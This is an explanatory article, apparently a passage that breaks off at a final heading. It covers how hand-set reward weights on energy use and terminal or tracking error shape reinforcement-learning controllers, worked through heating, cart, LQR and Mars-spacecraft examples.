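# How hand-set reward weights for energy use and terminal error shape what a reinforcement-learning controller optimises

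## Rewards, weights and the trade-off they set

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The designer writes a reward formula that scores each action, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller to make the total score as high as possible. Engineers use the method to control electric motors, walking robots, spacecraft and building heating, and AI companies use it to train language models. Many of these controllers must reach or hold a target while using little energy, fuel or computing time, and these two goals conflict. The usual formula adds a penalty for energy use to a penalty for missing the target, each multiplied by a weight that the designer picks. The ratio of the two weights sets how much energy the controller will use to get closer to its target.

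### Policy, episode, reward and return

A controller that heats one room might read the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the clock every fifteen minutes, then set the power of an electric heater. Its *policy* is the rule that turns those readings into a power setting. An old thermostat's policy is to switch on below 20 °C. In reinforcement learning, the policy is usually a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers. *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (Traue, Book and colleagues, 2019) defines a policy for motors in the same way, as a function from the system's states to the available actions.

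An *episode* is one run from a starting condition to an end, after which the simulator resets and the next run begins. For the room, an episode could be one simulated winter day of 96 decisions. Some episodes end early, as in the motor toolbox, where a run stops as soon as the motor exceeds a safety limit.

After each step the controller receives a *reward*, a single number. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Because the weather differs from day to day and sensors are noisy, the same policy can produce different returns, so training seeks the policy with the largest expected return. A policy that runs a heater hard at five in the morning gets low rewards at that hour, but it is still a good policy if the rewards for a warm room at seven make up for them. Many algorithms also apply a discount factor, which makes later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones.

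### The weighted sum

The reward that most of the following cases share has two terms:

reward = −(energy weight × energy used) − (error weight × error)

This *weighted sum*, also known as linear scalarisation, multiplies each quantity by a fixed weight and adds the results. Both terms have a minus sign, so the return cannot exceed zero. Control engineers often drop the minus signs and minimise the total as a cost, which is the same problem.

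The designer still has to decide when to charge for the error. Write $u_t$ for the energy used in step $t$, $e_t$ for the error after that step, $a$ for the energy weight and $b$ for the error weight. If the controller pays for its error at each of $T$ steps, the return is

$$G = -a\,(u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_T) - b\,(e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_T),$$

and $e_t$ is a *tracking error*. If it pays only once, when the episode ends, the return is

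$$G = -a\,(u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_T) - b\,e_T,$$

and $e_T$ is the *terminal error*. A room that must stay at 20 °C all night calls for a tracking error. A room that must be at 20 °C by seven in the morning calls for a terminal error, and the best policy will then let it go cold for most of the night.

When the reward counts error only at the end of the episode, changing the length of the time step can change the trade-off between energy and error, even if the weights stay the same. Suppose the energy term is the heater's power in watts, added up step by step, and the designer shortens the steps from fifteen minutes to seven and a half. The same heating now produces twice as many power readings, so the energy penalty doubles relative to the terminal error penalty, which is still applied once. A tracking error is added up at every step too, so both penalties double and the balance stays the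 same.

Weights can also determine which task a controller learns. The reward in the motor toolbox of Traue and colleagues contains only tracking errors for speed, torque, currents and other quantities, with no energy term. The user sets a weight for each error. To train a controller for speed or torque, the user puts the weight on the corresponding error, and any quantity with zero weight has no target.

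### Why only the ratio of the weights matters

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number $c$ does not change which policy is best. It multiplies every reward by $c$, and therefore every policy's expected return, so the policies stay in the same order. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) sketches the proof for discounted rewards, in which the constant factors out of the sum and multiplies the value of every action.

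Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so an energy weight of 1 with an error weight of 5 defines the same problem as 0.2 with 1. Authors fix the scale in different ways. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Multi-objective least squares*, set the first weight to 1 and call its term the primary objective. Others make the weights sum to 1.

Adding a constant to every reward can change which behaviour is best, unlike multiplying every reward by a positive constant. If all episodes have the same length, the added constant changes every return by the same amount and has no effect on the best behaviour. It can matter when the controller is able to end an episode early, because a controller that receives only penalties may do best by ending the episode. The motor toolbox offers its rewards both as pure penalties and shifted upwards so that a perfect step earns 1, and it returns the lowest possible reward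 when a motor breaks a limit.

The result about scaling concerns the best policy, which training may not find. Large rewards cause large adjustments to a neural network, and very small ones can leave it hardly learning. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, reported that multiplying all rewards by a common factor can greatly change the outcome, and that the effect is inconsistent across tasks. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) hypothesises that this happens because the algorithm compares the rewards with the network's own forecasts of return. These forecasts start as arbitrary numbers of a particular size, so far larger rewards would swamp them. In *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), scaling the reward by the size of the problem changed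 how often the learner found good policies.

Some algorithms are unaffected by the overall scale of the rewards. GRPO, a method widely used to train language models, normalises the rewards within each group of attempts at the same task, and *ViRA* (2026) proves that multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the normalised values. Other algorithms are sensitive to scale because they add a bonus for varied actions to the reward. The bonus has its own weight, so a designer who doubles the other weights must also double that one to keep the same trade-off.

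### The exchange rate

A weight has units. If the energy term is in watts, the energy weight is in reward per watt, and its numerical value means little on its own. The ratio of the two weights is easier to think about. If $a$ is the energy weight and $b$ is the error weight, using $u$ units of energy to remove $e$ units of error increases the reward as long as $au < be$, or equivalently $u/e < b/a$. The ratio $b/a$ is the *exchange rate*, the most energy the controller will use to remove one unit of error.

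Sinergym, a software package for training heating and cooling controllers on simulated buildings, ships with default weights that show the calculation. According to Sinergym's *Rewards*, the default energy penalty is 0.5 × 0.0001 for each watt, and the default comfort penalty is 0.5 × 1 for each degree by which the room lies outside a comfort range. Inside the range (20 to 23.5 °C in winter, in the documentation's example) there is no comfort penalty. So

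exchange rate = 0.5 per °C ÷ 0.00005 per W = 10,000 W per °C.

Because the controller pays both penalties at every step, an hour spent one degree too cold weighs as much as 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

The same weights can produce opposite behaviour in different buildings. Suppose a small house needs an extra 200 W to stay one degree warmer. Heating adds an energy penalty of 0.01 but avoids a comfort penalty of 0.5, so the controller will heat. If an office block needs an extra 15,000 W for the same degree, the energy penalty is 0.75, which exceeds the comfort penalty, and the controller will leave the offices a degree too cold. This is presumably why the later version of Sinergym's *Rewards* tells users to readjust the scaling constants for each building.

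When two weights must sum to 1, changing one also changes the other, so the trade-off shifts by a larger factor than either weight does. Lowering Sinergym's energy weight fivefold, from 0.5 to 0.1, raises the comfort weight from 0.5 to 0.9, so the exchange rate rises ninefold, to 90,000 W per degree.

For some pairs of quantities, market prices already give the right exchange rate. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, observe that a weighted sum usually suits objectives that are goods on an open market, since the weights are then their prices. Electricity has a market price, but an hour of cold in one's own living room does not, so somebody has to make one up.

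The rate is a single number here because both penalties are proportional to the quantities they penalise. If the penalty used the squared error instead, the rate would change with the size of the error, as in the cart example below.

### The trade-off frontier

The weights determine how much extra energy use is worth accepting for a given reduction in terminal error, while the physics of the room and the heater determine how much energy that reduction takes. The table compares four policies for the same winter day, using invented figures. The last three columns give the total penalty in kilowatt-hours at three exchange rates between terminal error and energy, with the lowest figure in each column in bold.

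| Policy | Electricity (kWh) | Discomfort (degree-hours) | Penalty at 0.5 kWh per degree-hour | Penalty at 1 kWh per degree-hour | Penalty at 2 kWh per degree-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater mostly off | 6 | 12 | **12** | 18 | 30 |
| Heating morning and evening | 10 | 5 | 12.5 | **15** | 20 |
| Heating all day | 16 | 1 | 16.5 | 17 | **18** |
| Heating at ill-chosen hours | 15 | 6 | 18 | 21 | 27 |

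Heating at ill-chosen hours uses more electricity than heating morning and evening and leaves the room less comfortable, so no pair of positive weights selects it. Moving between any two of the other three policies either saves electricity and reduces comfort, or does the reverse. Their outcomes make up the *trade-off frontier*, or Pareto frontier, where neither energy use nor error can fall without the other rising.

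The reward weights determine which point on the frontier the controller chooses. Heating morning and evening uses 4 kWh more than leaving the heater mostly off and removes 7 degree-hours, or about 0.57 kWh per degree-hour. Heating all day uses another 6 kWh and removes 4 more degree-hours, or 1.5 kWh per degree-hour. A controller with an exchange rate below 0.57 therefore leaves the heater mostly off, one with a rate between 0.57 and 1.5 heats morning and evening, and one with a higher rate heats all day. Sinergym's rate of 10 kWh per degree-hour is far above the threshold for heating all day.

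When the possible policies shade into one another, the frontier is a curve, and Boyd and Lall, in *Multi-objective least-squares*, describe the choice geometrically. Plot every achievable pair of outcomes, with one penalty on each axis. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weight fixes its slope. Slide the line towards lower penalties for as long as it still touches the achievable region, and the last point of contact is the best policy for that weight. A different weight tilts the line, and it comes to rest somewhere else on the curve. (On a curve with a dent in it, the line passes over some points at every tilt; a later section deals with those.)

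Raising the error weight never makes the error of the best policy larger. The proof takes two lines. Keep the energy weight at 1. Let policy 1, with energy $U_1$ and error $E_1$, be the best at error weight $b_1$, and let policy 2, with $U_2$ and $E_2$, be the best at a larger weight $b_2$. Each has the lowest penalty at its own weight, so

$$U_1 + b_1E_1 \le U_2 + b_1E_2 \quad\text{and}\quad U_2 + b_2E_2 \le U_1 + b_2E_1.$$

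Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the energies leaves $(b_2 - b_1)(E_2 - E_1) \le 0$. Since $b_2$ is the larger weight, $E_2$ cannot exceed $E_1$. This result underlies Boyd and Vandenberghe's working rule of increasing the weight on an objective that comes out too big.

The error need not fall in proportion to the increase in the exchange rate. In the table, raising the rate from 0.6 to 1.4 changes nothing, but raising it further to 1.6 increases electricity use by 60 per cent. Hayes and colleagues make the same point about a power plant, where an operator who wants to double the average output cannot expect to do so by doubling the weight on output.

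### Intention, reward and learned behaviour

The discussion so far has assumed that the designer ends up with the best policy for the chosen weights. In practice, the behaviour the designer wants, the best policy for the weights and the controller that training produces can all differ, and a gap between any two of them can make the controller disappointing.

The *intention* is what the designer wants, for instance that the people in a building are comfortable and the bill is tolerable. The *reward* is the formula, which counts watts and how many degrees a thermometer reading is outside a range. The *learned behaviour* is whatever policy the algorithm had produced when training stopped. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, call these the ideal, design and revealed specifications respectively, according to MacSurfer's *Google's DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail*. *Specification*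 is also the general word for translating the intention into the reward. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines it as conveying to a machine-learning system exactly what its designers want it to do.

In the heating example, a reward can favour behaviour the designer never wanted. A plain two-term reward penalises a cold office at three in the morning, when nobody is there, so it can favour heating an empty building. Sinergym offers an alternative reward that by default counts comfort only between nine in the morning and seven in the evening. Badly chosen weights can also produce unwanted behaviour, even when the reward has the right terms. If the weight on comfort relative to energy is ten times too high, the controller heats the right rooms at the right hours but runs up a bill that nobody would have agreed to.

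A controller may also fail to learn the behaviour its reward favours, even when the weights are sound. The algorithm may never have tried heating the room before the occupants arrive, or the scale of the rewards may have slowed its learning.

Poor training and a poorly chosen reward can both leave the room cold or the bill high. The designer can often tell which is at fault by taking a preferred policy, even a crude one written by hand, and comparing its return with the learned policy's under the same reward. If the preferred policy scores higher, training fell short, because a better policy under that reward existed. If it scores lower, more training will not help, because the reward gives the unwanted behaviour a higher return, and the designer has to change the weights or the terms.

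Most designers set the weights before they have seen the frontier, and often without working out the exchange rate the weights imply. The cases that follow help show when weights set this way produce the controller the designer intended.

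## A cart pushed to a target, solved by hand

A cart on a straight track is simple enough to solve with pencil and paper, for every pair of weights at once. The cart starts at position 0 and should be a distance $d$ away when time $T$ runs out. The controller sets the speed $u$ directly. Energy use rises with the square of the speed, as it does for anything dragged slowly through oil: at twice the speed the drag is twice as strong and acts over twice the distance each second. The controller also pays once, at the end, for the square of the final miss $m$, the distance still to go. With energy weight $a$ and error weight $b$, the total penalty is

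$$a\int_0^T u^2\,dt + b\,m^2.$$

The solution depends only on the ratio $\rho = b/a$. Nothing here involves learning, and the formulas describe the best policy for the reward.

### How far the cart goes

For any distance $x$ that the cart covers, a steady speed uses the least energy. To see this, write the speed as its average, $x/T$, plus a deviation that varies over time. The deviations cancel over the run, so the energy comes to $x^2/T$ plus the integral of the squared deviation, which is smallest when the cart never deviates. That leaves only the distance to choose. Divided by $a$, the penalty is

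$$\frac{x^2}{T} + \rho\,(d-x)^2.$$

Moving the stopping point a little further on adds energy at a rate of $2x/T$ per unit of distance and takes off miss penalty at a rate of $2\rho(d-x)$. At the best stopping point the two rates are equal, so $x = \rho T(d-x)$, and

$$u = \frac{\rho d}{1+\rho T}, \qquad m = \frac{d}{1+\rho T}.$$

For a distance of 1 and a duration of 1, the results are:

| Error weight ÷ energy weight (ρ) | Speed | Final miss | Energy |
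|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The cart never quite reaches the target, however large the error weight. With a squared miss, the exchange rate is $2\rho m$ units of energy per unit of distance, so it shrinks as the gap closes and is zero at the target. The energy needed to go further does not shrink, and is about 2 units per unit of distance near the target. At ρ = 9, the two rates are equal at a miss of 0.1, where both are 1.8. Stopping there saves fairly little energy, since the cart at ρ = 99 uses only 21 per cent more and misses by a tenth as much.

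The same shortfall appears when the controller acts in a few separate steps. In a control course problem from D'Andrea's *Quiz 1* (2010), two ovens heat a piece of material in turn, with equal weights on the squared heating in each oven and on the squared final error. Under the best policy, each oven closes a third of the original temperature gap, and a third remains. The cart formula also gives a miss of 1/3 of the distance for ρ = 1 and two steps. D'Andrea's solution suggests either dropping the energy penalty or raising the error weight, though the second reaches the target only in the limit of an infinite weight. Murray's *Optimal Control* (2006) derives the same limit for a system that drifts away from its target on its own.

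Because the miss is proportional to $d$, weights that leave a cart 10 centimetres short on a one-metre run leave it a metre short on a ten-metre run of the same duration. A designer who tunes the weights on short runs, and judges them by the miss in centimetres, will find larger misses on long ones. The miss and the energy also depend on the deadline. At ρ = 9, giving the cart ten times as long to cover the original distance cuts the miss from 0.1 to 0.011 and the energy from 0.81 to 0.098, with the same weights.

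So far the solution is a plan fixed in advance, whereas a policy must cover every position the cart might be in. The lecture notes *An Elementary Linear Regulator Problem* derive the policy by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the deadline. In the cart's terms the result is

$$u = \frac{\rho \times \text{distance left}}{1+\rho \times \text{time left}}.$$

This rule keeps the speed constant if nothing disturbs the cart. If someone puts the cart back at the start halfway through a run with ρ = 9, the speed rises from 0.9 to 1.64 and the cart ends 0.18 short of the target.

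### The shape of the penalties

Designers can penalise absolute errors instead of squared ones. The motor toolbox of Traue and colleagues, for instance, offers both options. Under an absolute penalty, an error ten times as large is penalised ten times as much, rather than a hundred times.

If the cart's energy penalty stays squared but the miss penalty becomes absolute, each unit of distance closer to the target reduces the weighted miss penalty by ρ, however far away the cart is. The energy needed for each extra unit of distance still rises with the distance covered, reaching $2d/T$ at the target. With $d = T = 1$, the best speed is therefore $u = \min(1, \rho/2)$. The cart falls short when ρ is below 2 and reaches the target exactly when ρ is 2 or more, so raising the error weight above 2 does not change the speed.

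An absolute energy penalty, $\int|u|\,dt$, suits a cart held back by dry friction, because the energy it uses depends on the distance covered and hardly at all on the speed. If both penalties are absolute, the total is $x + \rho(d-x)$, a straight line in $x$, so its lowest point lies at one end. Below ρ = 1 the cart stays put, above ρ = 1 it goes the whole way, and at exactly 1 every distance ties. A *weight sweep*, which trains one controller for each of several values of a weight, would show a sudden jump between staying put and going the whole way, which might look like a fault in the training.

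The next table gives the final miss for all four combinations with ρ = 9 and $T = 1$, at the original distance and at ten times that distance.

| Energy penalty | Miss penalty | Final miss, distance 1 | Final miss, distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Squared | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Squared | Absolute | 0 | 5.5 |
| Absolute | Squared | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Absolute | Absolute | 0 | 0 |

When both penalties are squared, the cart always stops a tenth of the distance short of the target. When the energy penalty is squared and the miss penalty is absolute, it travels at most 4.5 units in the time allowed, which is more than enough for the short run but less than half of the long one. When the energy penalty is absolute and the miss penalty is squared, it stops 0.056 units short of any target further away than that.

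Optimisation textbooks call a penalty *exact* if, above some finite weight, it gives the same solution as a hard constraint, a limit the controller must respect. According to the textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, an absolute penalty is exact once its weight exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier of the constrained problem, while a squared penalty is generally not exact at any weight. A constraint's Lagrange multiplier measures how much relaxing the constraint slightly would save, per unit of relaxation. Some training algorithms search for this multiplier by adjusting a weight during training. A cart that must arrive exactly at the target uses energy $d^2/T$, so allowing it to stop slightly short saves $2d/T$ per unit of distance. For $d = T = 1$ that is 2, the threshold found above. The chapter's example, minimising a number that must be at least 1, has a threshold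 of 1, as does the cart on dry friction.

Runs with a squared penalty can be used to estimate the threshold. The chapter shows that, under certain conditions, the marginal penalty on the remaining violation approaches the Lagrange multiplier as the weight grows. For the cart, this marginal penalty is $2\rho m$, which is 1.8 at ρ = 9 and 1.98 at ρ = 99, approaching 2. The estimate holds only for the run that produced it. At ten times the distance the threshold is 20, so a weight that guarantees arrival on every run has to exceed the highest threshold among them. The same requirement applies to heating controllers, as a later section describes.

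An absolute penalty has a corner at the target, which can cause problems for algorithms that rely on smooth slopes. A very large squared penalty causes numerical problems too, because the total then changes far more steeply in some directions than in others. Where the method allows it, the designer can instead make reaching the target a hard constraint. Murray (2010) notes in *Optimization-Based Control* that fixing the whole final state this way makes a final penalty redundant.

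### Discounting and step length

A discount factor can change the trade-off between energy use and terminal error even when the weights stay fixed. At 0.99 per step, a penalty applied after 100 steps counts for about 0.37 of its nominal size, and one applied after 500 steps for about 0.007. Energy used at the start keeps its full weight, so discounting reduces the penalty for the final miss relative to the penalty for early energy use.

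The miss does not grow by as much as those figures suggest, because the controller can postpone its effort to steps where energy is discounted too. Number the $N$ steps from 0 and call the discount factor γ. The best speed at step $k$ satisfies

$$\gamma^k u_k = \rho\,\gamma^N m,$$

so the speed grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step. Take ρ = 9 again and divide the run of duration 1 into 100 steps. The miss is then 0.15 instead of 0.10, and the cart ends the run 2.7 times as fast as it began. It uses about 8 per cent more energy than a steady cart covering the same distance. With 500 steps in the same duration the miss is 0.36, and nearly all the movement comes late, with a last step about 150 times as fast as the first.

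Setting the discount per second removes the dependence on the number of steps. In *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021), the discount for a step of δ seconds is the per-second factor raised to the power δ. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a per-second factor of 0.25, or about 0.95 for a 40-millisecond step. After four seconds, the longest the experiments ran, a penalty would count for only 0.4 per cent of its size.

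Heavy discounting can even make it optimal to let an error grow for ever. If an error doubles at each step without control, its square quadruples, but a discount factor of 0.2 makes the discounted penalty fall by a fifth per step, so the total is finite. With a high enough energy weight, the best policy then barely intervenes. *Discounted LQR* (2025) notes that the best controller for a discounted squared penalty may be unstable for this reason, but is guaranteed to be stable when the discount factor is close enough to 1. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in continuous time, where discounting the future too quickly makes the policy short-sighted.

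As with the heater, if the reward adds up $u^2$ at every step without multiplying by the step length δ, halving the time step doubles the energy penalty. The cart's behaviour then depends on the ratio ρδ. With steps of 0.01, a nominal ρ of 900 produces the behaviour of ρ = 9. If the steps are halved and the weights stay the same, the cart misses the target by 0.18.

Published benchmarks contain rewards of this kind. *Pre-implemented Rewards*, from PDE Control Gym, a package for controlling simulated fluids and other systems that extend over space, includes one example. This reward subtracts the final error once and a thousandth of the absolute input at every simulation step, without multiplying the input term by the step length.

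The usual fix is to multiply rewards by the step length, which is most of what *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) changes in the rewards of its test tasks. This works for penalties applied at every step, but a one-off final penalty should not be scaled. neverorfrog's *task layer*, a set of notes on the code of a robot-learning library, shows a loop that multiplies every term by its weight and by the step length. If a designer adds a final penalty to that loop, halving the step leaves the total energy penalty unchanged but halves the final penalty, which shifts their ratio exactly as before.

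### The linear-quadratic regulator and Bryson's rule

The cart is a small case of the *linear-quadratic regulator*, or LQR, a standard method in control engineering. "Linear" means that the system responds in proportion to its state and to the controller's inputs, and "quadratic" that the penalties are squares. The state $x$ is now a list of numbers, such as a position and a speed, measured from their targets, and $u$ is a list of inputs. Murray writes the total penalty as

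$$\int_0^T \left(x^\top Q x + u^\top R u\right)dt + x(T)^\top P_1\, x(T).$$

$Q$, $R$ and $P_1$ are matrices (square tables) of weights on tracking errors, inputs and terminal errors, respectively. Often only their diagonal entries are nonzero, and each of those entries is then the weight on the square of one quantity. For the cart, $Q = 0$, $R = a$ and $P_1 = b$.

The problem also has a simple solution when the run never ends and the penalty for distance from the target accumulates continuously. If $q$ is the weight on the squared distance and $r$ the weight on the squared speed, the best speed is $\sqrt{q/r}$ times the distance left, so quadrupling the error weight only doubles the speed at a given distance. The gap shrinks by the same percentage every second and tends to zero, since a lasting gap would add up to an infinite penalty.

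For larger systems, a computer finds the best controller from the matrices almost at once, and the designer's work is choosing the matrices. The textbook chapter *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control* admits that a quadratic penalty is "rarely the true design objective". It says that predicting a system's behaviour from a given pair of matrices is impractical, and suggests computing the response for a dozen or more combinations and picking one.

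*Bryson's rule* gives a first guess for the weights by setting each one to one over the square of the largest acceptable value of the quantity it weights. Hespanha explains in *Linear Quadratic Regulation (LQR)* that this scales every term so that its largest acceptable value is 1, which is especially useful when the quantities have very different units. He adds that the rule usually gives good results but is often just the start of trial and error.

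Suppose a miss of 0.1 and a speed of 1 are acceptable. Bryson's rule then gives an error weight of 1/0.1², or 100, and an energy weight of 1. With ρ = 100 the cart misses by 0.0099, about a tenth of the acceptable miss, and uses 21 per cent more energy than the 0.81 that a miss of 0.1 requires. The rule can also lead the cart to exceed a limit when it could have met both. If the largest acceptable speed is 0.95, a steady speed of 0.92 satisfies both limits, with a miss of 0.08, but the rule gives ρ = 90.25 and a speed of 0.989, which is too fast. The acceptable values enter the calculation only as a ratio, so the optimisation enforces neither of them.

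Weights taken from an existing controller need adjustment too. MathWorks' *Generate Reward Function from a Model Predictive Controller for a Servomotor* automatically converts the quadratic weights of a conventional motor controller into a reward, which it calls a starting point. Before training, the example multiplies the weight on the motor's angle error by 50 and the weight on changes in voltage by 10. The generated code squares both weights, so the penalties grow by factors of 2,500 and 100. The ratio between them therefore rises 25-fold, although the multipliers differ only by a factor of five.

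### Small errors that learned controllers leave

Squared penalties came into reinforcement learning largely by analogy with the LQR. In *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control*, Engel and Babuška (2014) argued that the analogy is weak because squared penalties allow the LQR to be solved by formula, which doesn't help a learning algorithm. They also found that squared penalties can leave a persistent error even when the energy weight is zero.

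Engel and Babuška used a simulated robot arm with one motor, which had to swing a small weight from hanging straight down to horizontal and hold it there. Holding the arm level takes a constant voltage, about 4 volts by the arm's listed parameters. Any penalty on voltage would have made it worthwhile to let the arm sag, so they left it out. The reward contained only the squared angle error, with weight 5, and the squared angular velocity, with weight 0.1. Each trial lasted 100 steps, or two seconds, and each experiment had 200 trials. They ran 50 experiments with each of three penalty shapes and averaged the error over the last 25 samples.

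| Penalty shape | Mean steady-state error | Approximate error in degrees (if in radians) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.1416 | 8 |
| Absolute value | 0.0452 | 3 |
| Square root | 0.2492 | 14 |

With the squared penalty, the arm quickly moved close to the target but settled visibly off it. The arm starts a quarter turn from the target, and the squared penalty for that error is about 120 times the penalty for the error at which it settled. One step at the start therefore adds more penalty than a whole trial spent at the error where it settled. Engel and Babuška found that in a typical run, the first ten or so steps accounted for over 90 per cent of the total squared penalty, compared with about 60 per cent with absolute values and 40 per cent with square roots.

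The square root made learning unstable, although by that logic it should have done best, since it gives small errors the most relative weight. Some experiments ended with almost no error and others with lasting oscillations, for reasons the researchers could not explain. With the absolute penalty, the time to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of final performance rose from 20 to 60 seconds of simulated experience, although the time to settle was about the same.

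Engel and Babuška also blamed discounting for the lasting error. They compared a policy that stopped short of the target with one that reached it but moved faster on the way, and so incurred a larger velocity penalty. Without discounting, the penalty for the lasting error would have built up enough to give the accurate policy the higher return in a trial of more than 100 steps. With discounting, the policy that stopped short had the higher return however long the trial lasted. The comparison shows that a policy with a lasting error can earn a higher return than one particular accurate policy, but a third policy might have earned more than both.

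In *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024) trained a controller to keep a simulated car at a set distance behind another, with squared penalties for the spacing error, the control input and changes in acceleration. The car settled 27 centimetres from the target distance. A conventional optimiser using the same penalties ended less than a thousandth of a millimetre off, with a total penalty of 9.12 against the learned controller's 9.24. Training had therefore missed a better policy under the same reward. However, holding a 27-centimetre error for all 600 steps adds only about 0.06 to the penalty, and an algorithm already within 1.3 per cent of the best possible total has little left to learn from.

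Switching to absolute penalties cut the car's final error to 3 millimetres but caused abrupt changes in acceleration, which passengers would feel. Wang and colleagues preferred to keep the squared penalties and add a penalty on accumulated error, counted only after the car should have settled, which reduced the final error to 7 millimetres. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) instead builds the accumulation into the controller itself, so that its output keeps changing while an error persists.

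## A spacecraft that must save propellant and arrive on target

A spacecraft with an electric engine faces a harder version of the cart's problem. It must match both the position and velocity of a moving planet, and burning propellant reduces the mass it can deliver. Zavoli and Federici (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design of Interplanetary Missions*, used a reward close to the two-term formula to train a neural network to fly such a spacecraft from Earth to Mars in simulation.

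The craft starts at 1,000 kg, and its engine pushes with at most half a newton, about the weight of a golf ball. The flight takes just under a year, in 40 steps of nine days. At each step the network reads the craft's position, velocity and mass and the time, and chooses a velocity change. The simulator applies the change all at once and lets the craft coast to the next step. The return is

return = −(propellant used) − 100 × (thrust excess) − 50 × (arrival error beyond 0.1%).

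Propellant use is measured as a fraction of the starting mass. The thrust excess is how far a chosen velocity change exceeds what the engine could deliver in nine days, divided by the Earth's orbital speed. The arrival error is the larger of two fractions: the distance from Mars divided by Mars's distance from the Sun, and the velocity mismatch divided by Mars's orbital speed.

### An arrival error that is free up to 0.1 per cent

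The reward gives propellant a weight of 1 and arrival error a weight of 50. A further 0.1 per cent of arrival error therefore lowers the return by 50 × 0.001, or 0.05, which is as much as burning 50 kg of propellant. Mars is 247 million kilometres from the Sun at the arrival date, so 0.1 per cent is 247,000 km, and the controller will burn up to 50 kg to get that much closer.

The same 50 kg penalty applies to a velocity mismatch of 22 metres per second, which the engine could remove from a 600 kg craft with about 0.7 kg of propellant. Such a mismatch rarely affects the return, because the simulator computes the last velocity change to match Mars's velocity. A mismatch remains only when the engine is too weak to make that change, so in most flights the weight of 50 applies to distance alone. Discounting also has little effect, because with a discount factor of 0.9999 a penalty after 40 steps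 keeps 99.6 per cent of its size.

The reward function does not penalise errors below the tolerance of 0.1 per cent. Zavoli and Federici set the tolerance at 1 per cent for the first half of training, so that the network could explore more widely, and then tightened it. The policy trained without disturbances ended with an error of 0.0999 per cent, just inside the tolerance, since a smaller error would not have increased its reward.

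That policy arrived with 600.23 kg, slightly more than the 599.98 kg of a conventional optimiser. Zavoli and Federici attribute the difference partly to the conventional method's accuracy, since it met the arrival conditions to within one part in a billion, and partly to having replaced continuous thrust with 40 separate velocity changes, so the learned policy solved a slightly easier problem.

Beyond the tolerance, the penalty is proportional to the error, so a large enough finite weight makes it best to stay within the tolerance, as with the cart's absolute penalty. A weight of 50 looks far larger than necessary. If the tolerance accounted for the whole 0.25 kg difference in final mass, removing the last 247,000 km of error would take about 0.25 kg of propellant, while leaving it would add a penalty of 50 kg. This estimate is rough because the separate velocity changes also affected the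 final mass.

Training the policy took two to three hours, while the conventional optimiser took a few seconds. There is little reason to prefer the learned policy for a flight without disturbances, and Zavoli and Federici argue for reinforcement learning on flights where disturbances occur.

### Noise and engine failures

They trained five more policies with the same reward, each with a different disturbance. The table gives each policy's result on an undisturbed flight and the share of disturbed flights that arrived within tolerance.

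| Disturbance in training | Final mass, undisturbed flight (kg) | Arrival error, undisturbed flight | Return, undisturbed flight | Disturbed flights within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600.23 | 0.0999% | −0.3998 | 0 to 18.8%, depending on the disturbance |
| Random changes in position and velocity | 588.41 | 0.0767% | −0.4116 | 80.0% |
| Measurement errors | 591.48 | 0.0782% | −0.4085 | 70.6% |
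| Thrust errors | 591.40 | 0.0814% | −0.4086 | 69.0% |
| A single engine failure | 575.98 | 0.3689% | −0.5585 | 69.8% |
| Multiple engine failures | 555.87 | 0.2273% | −0.5078 | 70.4% |

The policy trained without disturbances never met the tolerance when position and velocity varied at random. Its margin was only about 250 km. The random velocity changes are typically 50 metres per second in each direction, and one of that size nine days before arrival moves the craft by almost 39,000 km. The policy trained with these disturbances aims about 58,000 km inside the limit and burns 12 kg more propellant on an undisturbed flight. The weights and tolerance are the same in both cases, but the disturbances make it worth keeping part of the tolerance as a safety margin instead of using it all to save propellant.

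The two policies that trained with engine failures miss Mars by about 913,000 and 562,000 km when the engine works throughout. Their returns follow from the formula:

- single failure: −0.42402 − 50 × (0.003689 − 0.001) = −0.5585
- multiple failures: −0.44413 − 50 × (0.002273 − 0.001) = −0.5078

The second policy burns 20 kg more propellant, but its smaller miss reduces the arrival penalty by the equivalent of 71 kg.

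These misses occur because every training flight for these two policies included at least one failure, not because the error weight was low. Both policies aim slightly past Mars's orbit to compensate for thrust lost in a failure. On flights with failures, their average errors were 0.098 and 0.127 per cent. Training maximises the average return over the flights it contains, so a designer who also wants accurate arrivals with a healthy engine should include flights without failures. Raising the error weight above 50 would improve accuracy only on flights with failures.

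The reward also barely penalises a narrow failure. A craft that misses by 0.11 per cent counts as a failure in the last column of the table, yet its penalty is only as large as the one for burning 5 kg of propellant. If one flight in five missed by that much, the average penalty would be equivalent to 1 kg, so a policy that burned 2 kg more to bring those flights inside the limit would earn a lower return. Zavoli and Federici call better handling of constraints the most crucial point for future work and suggest constrained training, which is discussed in the heating case.

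### Converting arrival error into propellant

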